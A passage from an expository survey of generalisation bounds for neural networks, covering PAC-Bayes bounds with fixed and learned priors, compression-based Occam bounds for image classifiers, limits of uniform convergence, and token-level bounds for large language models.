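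A wide posterior is useful only if the noisy network still fits the data. This connects the bound to flat minima, regions of weight space where training error stays low in all directions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that the weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than those at a sharp one, and so have a shorter description.

One objection is that flatness depends on how the weights represent the function. For example, suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but makes the error ten times less sensitive to a given change in the first weight and ten times more sensitive to one in the second. If both weights originally tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their total KL divergence from the prior in the table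 was 4.6 nats. After the rescaling they tolerate noise of 1 and 0.01. The randomised predictor behaves exactly as before, but the KL divergence rises to 54 nats.

Flatness alone therefore cannot explain generalisation. The PAC-Bayes bound measures flatness relative to a prior fixed in advance, and it holds for both versions of the network. The user may quote the smaller of the two values, but a large value can result from an unlucky choice of representation rather than overfitting.

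### The first bounds for large networks

Hinton and van Camp trained networks with four hidden units by minimising the training error plus a KL term. Langford and Caruana later computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units, in 2001. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) extended the method to networks with far more weights than training examples and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for them.

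They used 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reduced the task to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Starting from the trained weights, they then minimised a smooth version of the PAC-Bayes bound by adjusting the mean and variance of every weight. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which are independent of the data and closer to the final weights than zero is. They also chose the prior's variance from a fixed list, accounting for the choice with a union bound. They drew 150,000 networks from the final randomised predictor to estimate its training error.

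For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is less than 0.02 bits per weight. The bound on the error rate was 16.1%, with 96.5% confidence. McAllester's form would have given about 24.5% for the same posterior. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%.

These bounds were about five to six times the noisy networks' test error of 3.2% to 3.5%. Part of the looseness may come from the posterior's simple shape. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be, and the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats, or about 290,000 bits. The labels contain only 55,000 bits, so independent Gaussian noise is an inefficient way to describe what this network had stored.

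The guarantee applies to the noisy network, not to the original network that SGD returned, which had a test error of 1.8% in the 600-unit case. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) extends such guarantees to the original by treating the noisy network as a surrogate. The original can be wrong on an input only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 16% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 19%. Measuring the disagreement rate requires fresh examples, but not labels.

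### Results with priors that have seen no data

Progress with this kind of prior has been slow. On the full ten-digit MNIST task, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a bound of 21.7% with a convolutional network and 31.6% with a fully connected one. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) derived tighter formulas for the limit on R(Q) and a more direct way to minimise the bound on the error rate. Their best bound for the same fully connected architecture was 31.5%, only 0.1 percentage points lower.

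On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues' best error bound was 73.8%, for a small convolutional network with about 10,000 weights. Random guessing has an error of 90%. For larger networks, training to minimise the bound left the posterior at the prior. They call their bounds the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but Lotfi and colleagues had obtained a bound of 58.2% in 2022 with compressed deterministic networks. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute their results to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even if the network uses only a few directions in weight space. They think it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes theory in its present form will explain why deep learning works.

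Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, tries to remove this dependence by placing the prior on data distributions instead of weights. Training on data drawn from this prior gives a distribution over networks. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the data distributions that produced them. Vashishtha reports bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. This is one result on an easy data set, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide to what the method can currently do.

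### Priors learned from part of the data

The proof only requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. A user can therefore train the prior on part of the training set and compute the bound on the remaining m examples. The posterior may still use all the data. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) explains that the empirical risk is then computed on those m examples alone, and m replaces n throughout the bound. The prior may even depend on every training example if these are mixed with ghost examples and the prior does not depend on which ones were used for training. Grünwald and colleagues develop this idea.

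*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a nonvacuous bound can require learning the prior from data. Among priors chosen without the training data, the one with the smallest expected KL divergence is the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. With this prior, the expected divergence equals the mutual information between the training set and the model. Computing this prior requires knowing the data distribution, and in some problems even this prior gives a vacuous bound.

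Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 noisy examples, using each once, with decreasing step sizes. Most of the noise in the weights comes from the first few examples, and a prior chosen without them cannot predict it. Choosing the prior using the first 24 examples and computing the bound on the other 76 lowers the expected bound from above 100% to about 15%.

Dziugaite and colleagues obtained an error bound of about 11% on MNIST for a network with Gaussian noise added to its SGD-trained weights. By minimising the bound directly, they reached 23% on CIFAR-10 for a network with an average test error of about 20%. Both the bound and the test error fell as they used more of the training set to choose the prior, up to around 90%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained even lower bounds, and the table below shows some of them. The KL column is in nats per example, and the last two columns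 refer to the randomised predictor.

| Network and share of data used for the prior | Test error of the prior's central network | KL per example | Test error after training | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, none | 94.8% | 0.1039 | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 50% | 1.04% | 0.0001 | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 14.9% | 0.0003 | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50%, objective A | 25.2% | 0.0035 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
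| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50%, objective B | 25.2% | 0.0611 | 23.1% | 37.3% |

Objectives A and B are two training objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. B penalises the KL divergence less.

### Whether the prior does the learning

In the second and third rows of the table, the prior's central network is already about as accurate as the final predictor. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such bounds explain little about why networks generalise. The prior contains whatever the network learned from the first part of the data, and the bound doesn't count the complexity of what was learned there. In their own experiments the KL divergence fell almost to zero, which left little more than Hoeffding's inequality applied to a held-out set. They also computed that simpler bound for networks trained on part of the data, and found it at least as tight as published PAC-Bayes bounds with learned priors.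 García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their study for the same reason.

For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, for example, the PAC-Bayes bound was 16.7%. If a single fixed network gets 14.9% of 15,000 held-out images wrong, the bound for one model limits its population risk to about 15.7% at the same confidence. The posterior learned more in the 9-layer network, as its two rows show. Objective B improved on the prior by about two percentage points, but the larger KL divergence raised the bound to 37.3%.

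Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who only wants a tight guarantee should train on most of the data and test on the rest. They learn the prior to find out how SGD behaves. They trained one network on all the data and another on a fraction of it, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples at the beginning. The second network's weights predicted the first's fairly well, which suggests that most of the randomness in SGD enters early in training. The bound also became looser when they trained the network to a lower training error, because the additional training changed the weights in ways the prior could not predict. A held-out test would show neither result. But a bound with a learned prior explains generalisation only for the step from prior to posterior, and in the tightest published examples almost no learning takes place in that step.

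## Compressing the weights of image classifiers, and what the resulting bounds explain

An Occam bound for a large image classifier is useful only if the network can be described in far less than one bit per weight, so rounding the weights is not enough. Researchers instead look for a much simpler network that makes similar predictions, and apply the bound to that network. In the work described first, they fix the prior before seeing any training data, so the bound counts everything the simpler network has learned from the training set.

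### Layers that damp noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) began by adding random noise to the input of one layer of a trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers. The noise had a norm equal to 10% of the input's, and the relative error it caused shrank quickly through the later layers. A network that damps random errors can tolerate imprecise storage of its layers, as long as the storage errors resemble random noise.

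The damping comes from the way a layer treats different directions. Random noise spreads over all directions equally. A trained weight matrix A amplifies a few directions strongly, and the inputs x that arise from real images lie mostly along these. The ratio

‖A‖² ‖x‖² / ‖Ax‖²,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, measures how sensitive the layer is to noise at x. It is 1,000 for a layer that copies 1,000 coordinates unchanged, and 1 for a layer that passes on only the component along x. Arora and colleagues take the inverse square root of this ratio at the worst training example and call it the layer cushion. A large cushion means strong damping.

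To compress a layer with weight matrix A, the sender and receiver first agree on k random matrices with entries +1 and −1. For each random matrix, the sender multiplies its entries by the matching entries of A and transmits the sum of the products. The receiver multiplies each random matrix by its sum and averages the results to estimate A, with errors that behave like Gaussian noise. The larger the cushions of this layer and the later ones, the fewer sums the sender needs to transmit. The random matrices add nothing to the description length because they don't depend on the data.

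Suppose the compressed network g has q parameters, each with r possible values, and its score for every label stays within γ of the original network's score on every training example. Arora and colleagues prove that the risk of g is at most the share of training examples on which the original's score for the right label does not exceed every other score by more than γ, plus a term of order √(q log r / n), where n is the number of training examples. This is the Occam bound for a description of q log₂ r bits.

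On a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the twelfth layer from 2.36 million weights to about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1%. The early layers hardly compressed. For the sixth layer, the formula gave 3.5 million effective parameters, nearly six times the number of actual weights. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth, and together they still far exceed the 50,000 training images, so the bound is vacuous. The best bound based on the norms of the weight matrices was much worse, at about 10¹⁵ on the same scale.

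The cushions are related to generalisation. Arora and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to 100% training accuracy, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and one on shuffled labels. The network trained on the true labels had larger cushions. In the VGG-19 run, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had reached almost zero.

### The first bound for ImageNet

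Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression methods that engineers had developed for running networks on phones. They pruned the networks, setting many of the weights to zero, and rounded each remaining weight to one of a few shared values. The code records the positions of the nonzero weights, the shared values, and which of those values each nonzero weight takes.

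They first applied this to LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST with 431,000 weights. They kept 1.5% of the weights and rounded them to 16 values per layer, which gave a code of 8.1 kilobytes. They then added Gaussian noise to the nonzero weights and used a prior that was a mixture of Gaussians centred on the values the code can represent. As in the bits-back argument, tolerance to noise reduces the net description length, here by 1.9 kilobytes. The bound on the error rate was 46%.

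For ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they pruned two thirds of the weights of MobileNet, a compact network. The compressed network took 452 kilobytes, or 350 after the adjustment for noise. The noisy network classified 65% of the training images correctly. The bound limited its error on new images to 96.5%, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 3.5%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The pruned network classified 60% of validation images correctly.

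McAllester's form of the PAC-Bayes bound would have given more than 120% here. Zhou and colleagues used a form due to Olivier Catoni that is tighter when the KL divergence is large. For any γ > 0 fixed in advance, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−γR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−γ)].

With a small correction, the user can choose γ afterwards. A training error of 35% and a divergence of about 1.6 nats per image give a bound of about 97% at γ = 4. Whenever the training error is below 100% and the divergence is finite, a large enough γ brings the bound below 100%, so a result under 100% means little with this form.

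Zhou and colleagues also prove that, conversely, an algorithm that overfits returns models that have no short description on average. Their proof draws n pairs of examples and flips a coin for each pair to decide which member to train on. If the model overfits, an error on an example is evidence that the example was not in the training set, so the model contains information about the coin flips. The model's entropy must be at least as large as the amount of this information. For a training error of zero and a population risk of 90%, the entropy is at least 0.76 bits per training example. Steinke and Zakynthinou later used the same kind of pairs and coin flips to define conditional mutual information.

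Pruning experiments are consistent with the converse only at high compression. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, always to 100% training accuracy. Pruning half of the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned further, training accuracy fell faster for networks trained with a larger share of random labels.

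### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts from a network that was free to use all its weights. Lotfi and colleagues restrict the network from the beginning, so that there is less to describe. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Use an agreed random seed to generate the D starting weights θ₀ and a matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. Train only a vector w of d numbers, and set the weights to θ₀ + Pw.
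2. Round each of the d numbers to one of a few levels, and continue training the numbers and the levels together.
3. Encode the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which gives frequent levels shorter codes. This takes at most dH + 2 bits, rounded up, where H is the entropy of the level frequencies.
4. Add 16 bits for the value of each level, log₂ d bits (rounded up) for its frequency, and a few bits for the chosen settings and the length of the code.
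5. Insert the total length and the rounded network's training error into Catoni's bound.

The best CIFAR-10 result used d = 3,500 and seven levels. With seven levels, the entropy is at most 2.81 bits per number, so the rounded numbers take at most 9,828 bits. The levels and their frequencies take another 196. The total is about 10,000 bits (1.2 kilobytes), or 0.2 bits per training image. The number of weights D doesn't appear in the formula, because the receiver generates θ₀ and P from the seed. For a million weights, P would have 3.5 billion entries, so Lotfi and colleagues build it from two much smaller random matrices.

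The table compares the resulting bounds, all with 95% confidence, with those from a version of the method that prunes the network instead. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The pruning bound for ImageNet comes from Zhou and colleagues. The last column gives the test errors of networks without subspace compression, where available. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 errors are from networks trained by Bazinet and colleagues, and the ImageNet error is from Zhou and colleagues' pruned MobileNet.

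| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound with subspace training | Bound with pruning | Test error for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 54.9% | – |
| SVHN | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 74.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 100% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99.9% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% | 40% |

The bounds for the smaller image datasets are far better than earlier ones with data-independent priors, but none is close to the test error of a good network. One reason is that the compressed networks fit the training data poorly. The bounds and code lengths imply that the compressed CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 30% of its training images, and the ImageNet network roughly 70%. The ImageNet code is more than seven times shorter than the one from Zhou and colleagues, but the network's training error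 is about twice as high, so the bound improved by only three percentage points.

### Changing the data and the network

Lotfi and colleagues used these bounds to test whether compressibility varies with known influences on generalisation. They compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network compressed better and its bound was lower. When they rearranged the pixels of all images, which destroys the local patterns that filters detect, the convolutional network compressed worse than the fully connected one, which was unaffected because it treats all pixel arrangements alike.

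With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every value of d. The networks could not fit the labels when d was small, and the code was longer than the labels when d was large.

Built-in symmetry had a similar effect. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network whose features rotate with the image in 45-degree steps, and an ordinary network with almost the same number of weights (about 1.45 million). The symmetric network compressed better and had a lower bound on rotated digits, but it had no advantage on upright ones.

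Transfer learning lowered the bounds further. In this setting, θ₀ is a network trained on another dataset, and the code describes only the changes made for the new task. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1% and the CIFAR-100 bound from 94.6% to 81.3%. The CIFAR-10 code shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes. Most of the gain came from a better fit, since the new numbers imply a training error of about 14% instead of 30%. The bound is valid because the earlier training did not use the CIFAR-10 examples, but the code length leaves out what the network learned from ImageNet.

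Lotfi and colleagues found little support in their bounds for the common view that networks generalise well because of the randomness of SGD, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. On MNIST, the bound was 11.2% when training used all examples at every step and 11.6% with SGD. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the corresponding bounds were 75.3% and 74.7%.

Larger networks tend to generalise better in practice, but the method does not predict this. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their convolutional network and found that larger versions compressed by a greater factor, but the code still grew slowly with width. The bound was lowest for a network with slightly more weights than training images. They suggest that a better compression method might reverse this result. In one experiment with noisy labels and d fixed at 35,000, however, both the bound and the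 test error rose with width and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

### From the compressed network back to the original

All the guarantees so far apply to the compressed network, not the original. The two may agree on every training example and still differ on new ones, because both depend on the training data. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that one could extend the guarantee to the original by showing that the noise damping they measured on the training examples also occurs on all other inputs.

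The obvious way to extend a bound from the compressed network g to the original network f is to add the average difference between their outputs on fresh inputs. Limiting this difference using only the training data would normally require a bound for all networks of the original size, which would again depend on the parameter count. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, consider only pairs of networks whose outputs are close on average over the data distribution. They measure how well the differences f − g within this smaller set can fit random labels, a quantity known as local Rademacher complexity.

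Their bound for the original network is small if its weight matrices are close to matrices of low rank. Under this assumption, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the width of the layers, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. The result is hard to use for a particular network because, as Bazinet and colleagues point out, it contains constants that nobody can compute.

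*Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (Sefidgaran and Zaidi, 2023) instead defines compression by its effect on the generalisation gap. It requires, roughly, that models from a short list can replace the originals while changing the squared gap by at most ε on average. The bound on the original models' gap then contains the logarithm of the list's length, with ε added under the square root. Because each gap involves a population risk, one cannot check from the training examples alone whether a given list meets the condition.

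The disagreement bound of Bazinet and colleagues gives numbers for specific networks. They count how often f and g disagree on fresh, unlabelled examples, use an exact binomial calculation to turn this count into an upper limit on the disagreement rate, and add that limit to the bound for g. The table shows their results, at 99% confidence, for a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

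| Surrogate model | Bound for the original on MNIST | Bound for the original on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Noisy weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Trained on selected examples (sample compression) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Test error of the original | 0.5% | 5.8% |

For the same two networks, a recent bound based on weight norms was about 3 × 10⁸ percent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10. The new bounds are a large improvement for unmodified networks, but weaknesses in the surrogates carry over to them. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original network added another 14.9 percentage points to the original's bound.

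An inaccurate surrogate raises the bound through both its own risk and its disagreement with the original. If g is wrong 9.1 percentage points more often than f, the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of inputs. The sum of g's risk and the disagreement rate is then at least 18.2 points above f's risk, which puts it at 24% or more in this case, even with unlimited data. A much lower bound would require a surrogate that is both simple and almost as accurate as the original.

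Unlabelled examples are often easy to get, and Bazinet and colleagues found that one or two thousand were enough for a stable result on MNIST. If the examples have labels, an ordinary test gives a much tighter bound. With labels for the 10,800 images in their MNIST disagreement set, an error rate of 0.5% would give an upper limit of about 0.7%. The disagreement bound is also useful for comparing two models when neither has a guarantee of its own. For two text classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues showed that certain ways of storing each weight in 4 bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

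### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give a reason why bounds for original networks are so hard to obtain. A uniform convergence bound is a single number that limits the difference between empirical and population risk, in both directions, for every model in a set. Nagarajan and Kolter construct a problem in which the algorithm has almost no generalisation gap, yet the bound is nearly 100% even when the set contains only the models that the algorithm returns on typical training sets.

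Each input in their problem has two parts. The first is a fixed vector multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The second is Gaussian noise in a very large number of dimensions, independent of the label. The algorithm trains a linear classifier with one gradient step from zero, which amounts to multiplying each training input by its label and summing.

Multiplying the classifier's score by the true label gives a number that is positive when the answer is correct. Suppose the first part of the input contributes 4 to this number. On a fresh example, the noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training set, so it contributes almost nothing and the classifier is right. On a training example, the noise contributes its own squared length, say 32, because the classifier's weights include that same noise vector, and the total is about 36.

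If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and change nothing else, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered training set is as probable as the original. Any collection of typical training sets with probability above one half therefore contains some training set together with its altered version. The classifier learned from the first has an empirical risk of 100% on the second and a population risk near zero, so a bound that covers both training sets must be close to 100%.

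Nagarajan and Kolter also found this problem in a nonlinear classifier, a wide ReLU network that they trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified the moved points.

This argument applies to the Occam bound if the code describes the original classifier. The bound has a two-sided version, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For most training sets, this version must hold on both the original set and the altered one. The gap on the altered set is nearly 100%, so for most training sets the classifier's codeword must have at least about 2.9 bits per training example, whichever code the user fixed. At that length the ordinary one-sided bound is vacuous too. The argument also applies to the bound of Suzuki and colleagues, because Rademacher complexity limits gaps in both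 directions.

It does not apply to a compressed classifier. Deleting the weights for the noise leaves a classifier that scores 4 on every example, whether from the training set, the altered set or the distribution. If the first part of the input has few dimensions, this classifier has a short description and a tight Occam bound.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) develop this idea in *In defense of uniform convergence*. They write the risk of the learned model as the risk of a surrogate model plus the difference between the two risks, and apply uniform convergence only to the surrogate. The surrogate may have a higher training error than the original, but its generalisation gap is easier to bound. For a problem like Nagarajan and Kolter's, they construct the surrogate by keeping some of the information in the training data and averaging over the rest, such as the noise. Their second example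 is linear regression that fits noisy labels exactly, where the surrogate is the model fitted to the labels without the noise.

Both examples have a known data distribution, so Negrea and colleagues can calculate how far the original's risk is from the surrogate's. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so Bazinet and colleagues need fresh data to measure the disagreement. The objection doesn't apply to their method because, as with an ordinary test set, the original network was fixed before it was evaluated on that data.

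### No bound is tight for every problem

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. For models large enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound computed from the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the population risk for every algorithm and every data distribution.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, coin flips determine their true labels, and the training set has 50,000 examples. One learner memorises the training labels and flips its own coins for all other inputs, so its population risk is about 47.5%. Another learner ignores the data and, by luck, always returns the true labelling, so its risk is zero. In both cases the model is a random labelling that agrees with all 50,000 training examples, so it is impossible to tell from the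 model and training set which learner was used. A valid bound must be at least 47.5% for nearly all such pairs, which is far too high for the lucky learner.

Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm generalises well on enough of the possible distributions, even a bound that takes the algorithm into account cannot be tight on all of them.

This theorem covers compression bounds. Nearly all labellings of a million inputs need about a million bits under any code, so the Occam bound is vacuous for the lucky learner's perfect model. But the theorem does not show that the bound is always loose. A compression bound is tight when a model with a short codeword fits the data well, which the user can check because both the code length and the training error are known.

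### What a low number explains

A bound can also be tight without explaining anything. Lotfi and colleagues raise this objection to priors learned from part of the training data. Using such priors, they obtained bounds of 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet, but in all three cases the best value of d was zero, so no learning took place after the prior was learned. A similar objection applies to the compressed surrogates of Bazinet and colleagues. The one for CIFAR-10 was first trained on half of the training set, and the 250 or so bits learned afterwards improved it only marginally, if at all.

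A data-independent bound comes with a two-part code for the training labels. The CIFAR-10 labels take 20.3 kilobytes, while Lotfi and colleagues' best model and its corrections together take 8.6 kilobytes. That total includes everything the model learned from the labels. This compression supports their claim that the structure of real data makes simple models possible, and agrees with their experiments on pixels, labels and symmetry.

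The explanation covers only networks that someone has compressed. It does not account for the 6% test error that ordinary training, without restriction to a subspace, reaches on CIFAR-10, where the bound on the compressed network's test error is 58%. Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim that a model must be compressible to generalise. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is a counterexample to that claim, because it has almost no test error but no code fixed in advance can describe it briefly.

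## Compression bounds for language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, called the context. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that appears in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.6 bits (10.8 nats) per token, and a bound on the loss is vacuous if it is no lower than this.

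The proof of the Occam bound fails for language models because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent examples and losses in a fixed range. The tokens of a text depend on the ones before them, and the log loss has no upper limit because a model can give the next token a probability close to zero.

### Limiting the worst loss

Prediction smoothing removes the first obstacle. It mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

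p(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α/V.

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). For GPT-2 and α = 0.1 this limit is 18.9 bits, and the smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. With α = 0.001, the extra loss is almost zero but the limit rises to 25.6 bits. The Occam bound then holds for the smoothed model if we multiply its square root by the width of the range of possible losses,

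Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

The user can choose α after training, as long as the description of the model includes the choice.

### From documents to tokens

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models avoided the second obstacle by treating each document as a single example. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) assumed that documents are independent and defined the loss on a document as its average loss per token. Their corpus, OpenWebText, has nine billion tokens but only about a thousandth as many documents, so the model's description had to be very short for the bound to be non-vacuous.

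SubLoRA combines the random-subspace training of the earlier image bounds with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, which have far fewer entries. In SubLoRA, a fixed random projection of a short trained vector produces those entries. With 50,000 trained numbers and 11 levels per number, both among the settings tested, the code takes at most 173,000 bits, or 0.0014 bits for each of the 124 million weights in the smallest GPT-2.

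The best bound was 12.1 bits per token. LoRA alone gave 13.1, and the random subspace alone gave 14.6. An uncompressed model of the same architecture gave 70.8, far above the 15.6 bits for random guessing. But compression raised the model's loss on held-out text from 4.4 to 10.5 bits per token, and the compressed model's samples were ungrammatical strings of common words and punctuation. The bounds still depended on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became looser, and the bound on the error rate of the model's top guess became vacuous.

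A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. Fix a model and consider one position in the text. Given the context, the model has an expected loss, averaged over the tokens that could have come next in real text. Subtract from this the loss on the token that did come next. The difference can be positive or negative, but given everything earlier in the text its average is zero. Sequences with this property are called martingale differences, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to them without requiring independence. The union bound over all models in the code works as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every smoothed model satisfies

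average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where L is the description length in bits, m is the number of tokens, and the left-hand side averages over the contexts in the training text.

With about a thousand times as many examples, the description can be about a thousand times as long for the same penalty. Lotfi and colleagues no longer needed to restrict the training, so they took published models, rounded the weights to a few bits each and compressed the resulting files. They also added a small layer that sets α separately for each token, so that the model smooths more where its predictions are less certain. The table gives their bounds and the earlier bound for documents.

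| Model | Examples | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, SubLoRA | documents | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, SubLoRA | tokens | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | tokens | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights, rounded after training | tokens | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | tokens | 4.3 | 15.0 |
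| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | tokens | 6.4 | 15.0 |

The bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models use a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text Meta trained these models on, but the bounds hold regardless of how Meta obtained the weights.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the last few tokens. The lowest bound was 10.5 bits, for a chain that used one previous token. Longer contexts made the tables so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits for four previous tokens. A GPT-2 model limited to the same four-token context had a bound of 7.9 bits. The guarantee for GPT-2 therefore covers more than the frequencies of single tokens and pairs.

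Within both families, the larger models predict text better but have worse bounds, because their longer descriptions raise the bound by more than their lower training loss reduces it. At 2 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 takes about 140 billion bits to describe. If the losses have a range of 18 bits, the square-root term is about 3.6 bits per token, compared with 1.1 for the 7-billion-weight version.

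### What fixed contexts leave out

The token-level guarantee bounds the model's loss when the contexts in the training text stay fixed and only the next token after each one is drawn again. It does not cover the new contexts a model receives in use.

The difference matters most where the context determines the next token. Suppose every context in a corpus allows only one next token. Drawing that token again always gives the same result, so the gap between expected and training loss is zero for every model, including a table that stores the corpus and fails on any other text.

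Ordinary text is less predictable than that. Lotfi and colleagues used the smaller LLaMA2 model to estimate how much the next token varies after contexts from the training corpus. They found high entropy in many places, especially at the start of a sentence. A model that had only stored the observed tokens would do badly on resampled tokens in those places. They also estimated the loss on resampled tokens for four sizes of GPT-2, and found a correlation of 98% with the models' published accuracy on other tasks. Four models from one family are weak evidence, because almost any measure that improves with size would correlate with accuracy.

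Fixed contexts are the natural choice in some applications, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acid to substitute at some position. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.6 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.9 for guessing.

### A bound for compute-optimal models

With Azuma's inequality, the guarantee gets worse as models grow, even though larger models perform better in practice. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee that improves as models grow by letting the training set grow with the model, as developers do, and by using a tighter inequality.

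For a given amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, imply that the loss is lowest at around 20 training tokens per weight, whatever the compute budget. At b bits per weight, the description of such a model takes about b/20 bits per training token, regardless of the model's size. The image classifiers in earlier experiments had far more weights than training examples, but these language models have more training tokens than weights, so even a plain count of the stored bits gives a useful bound.

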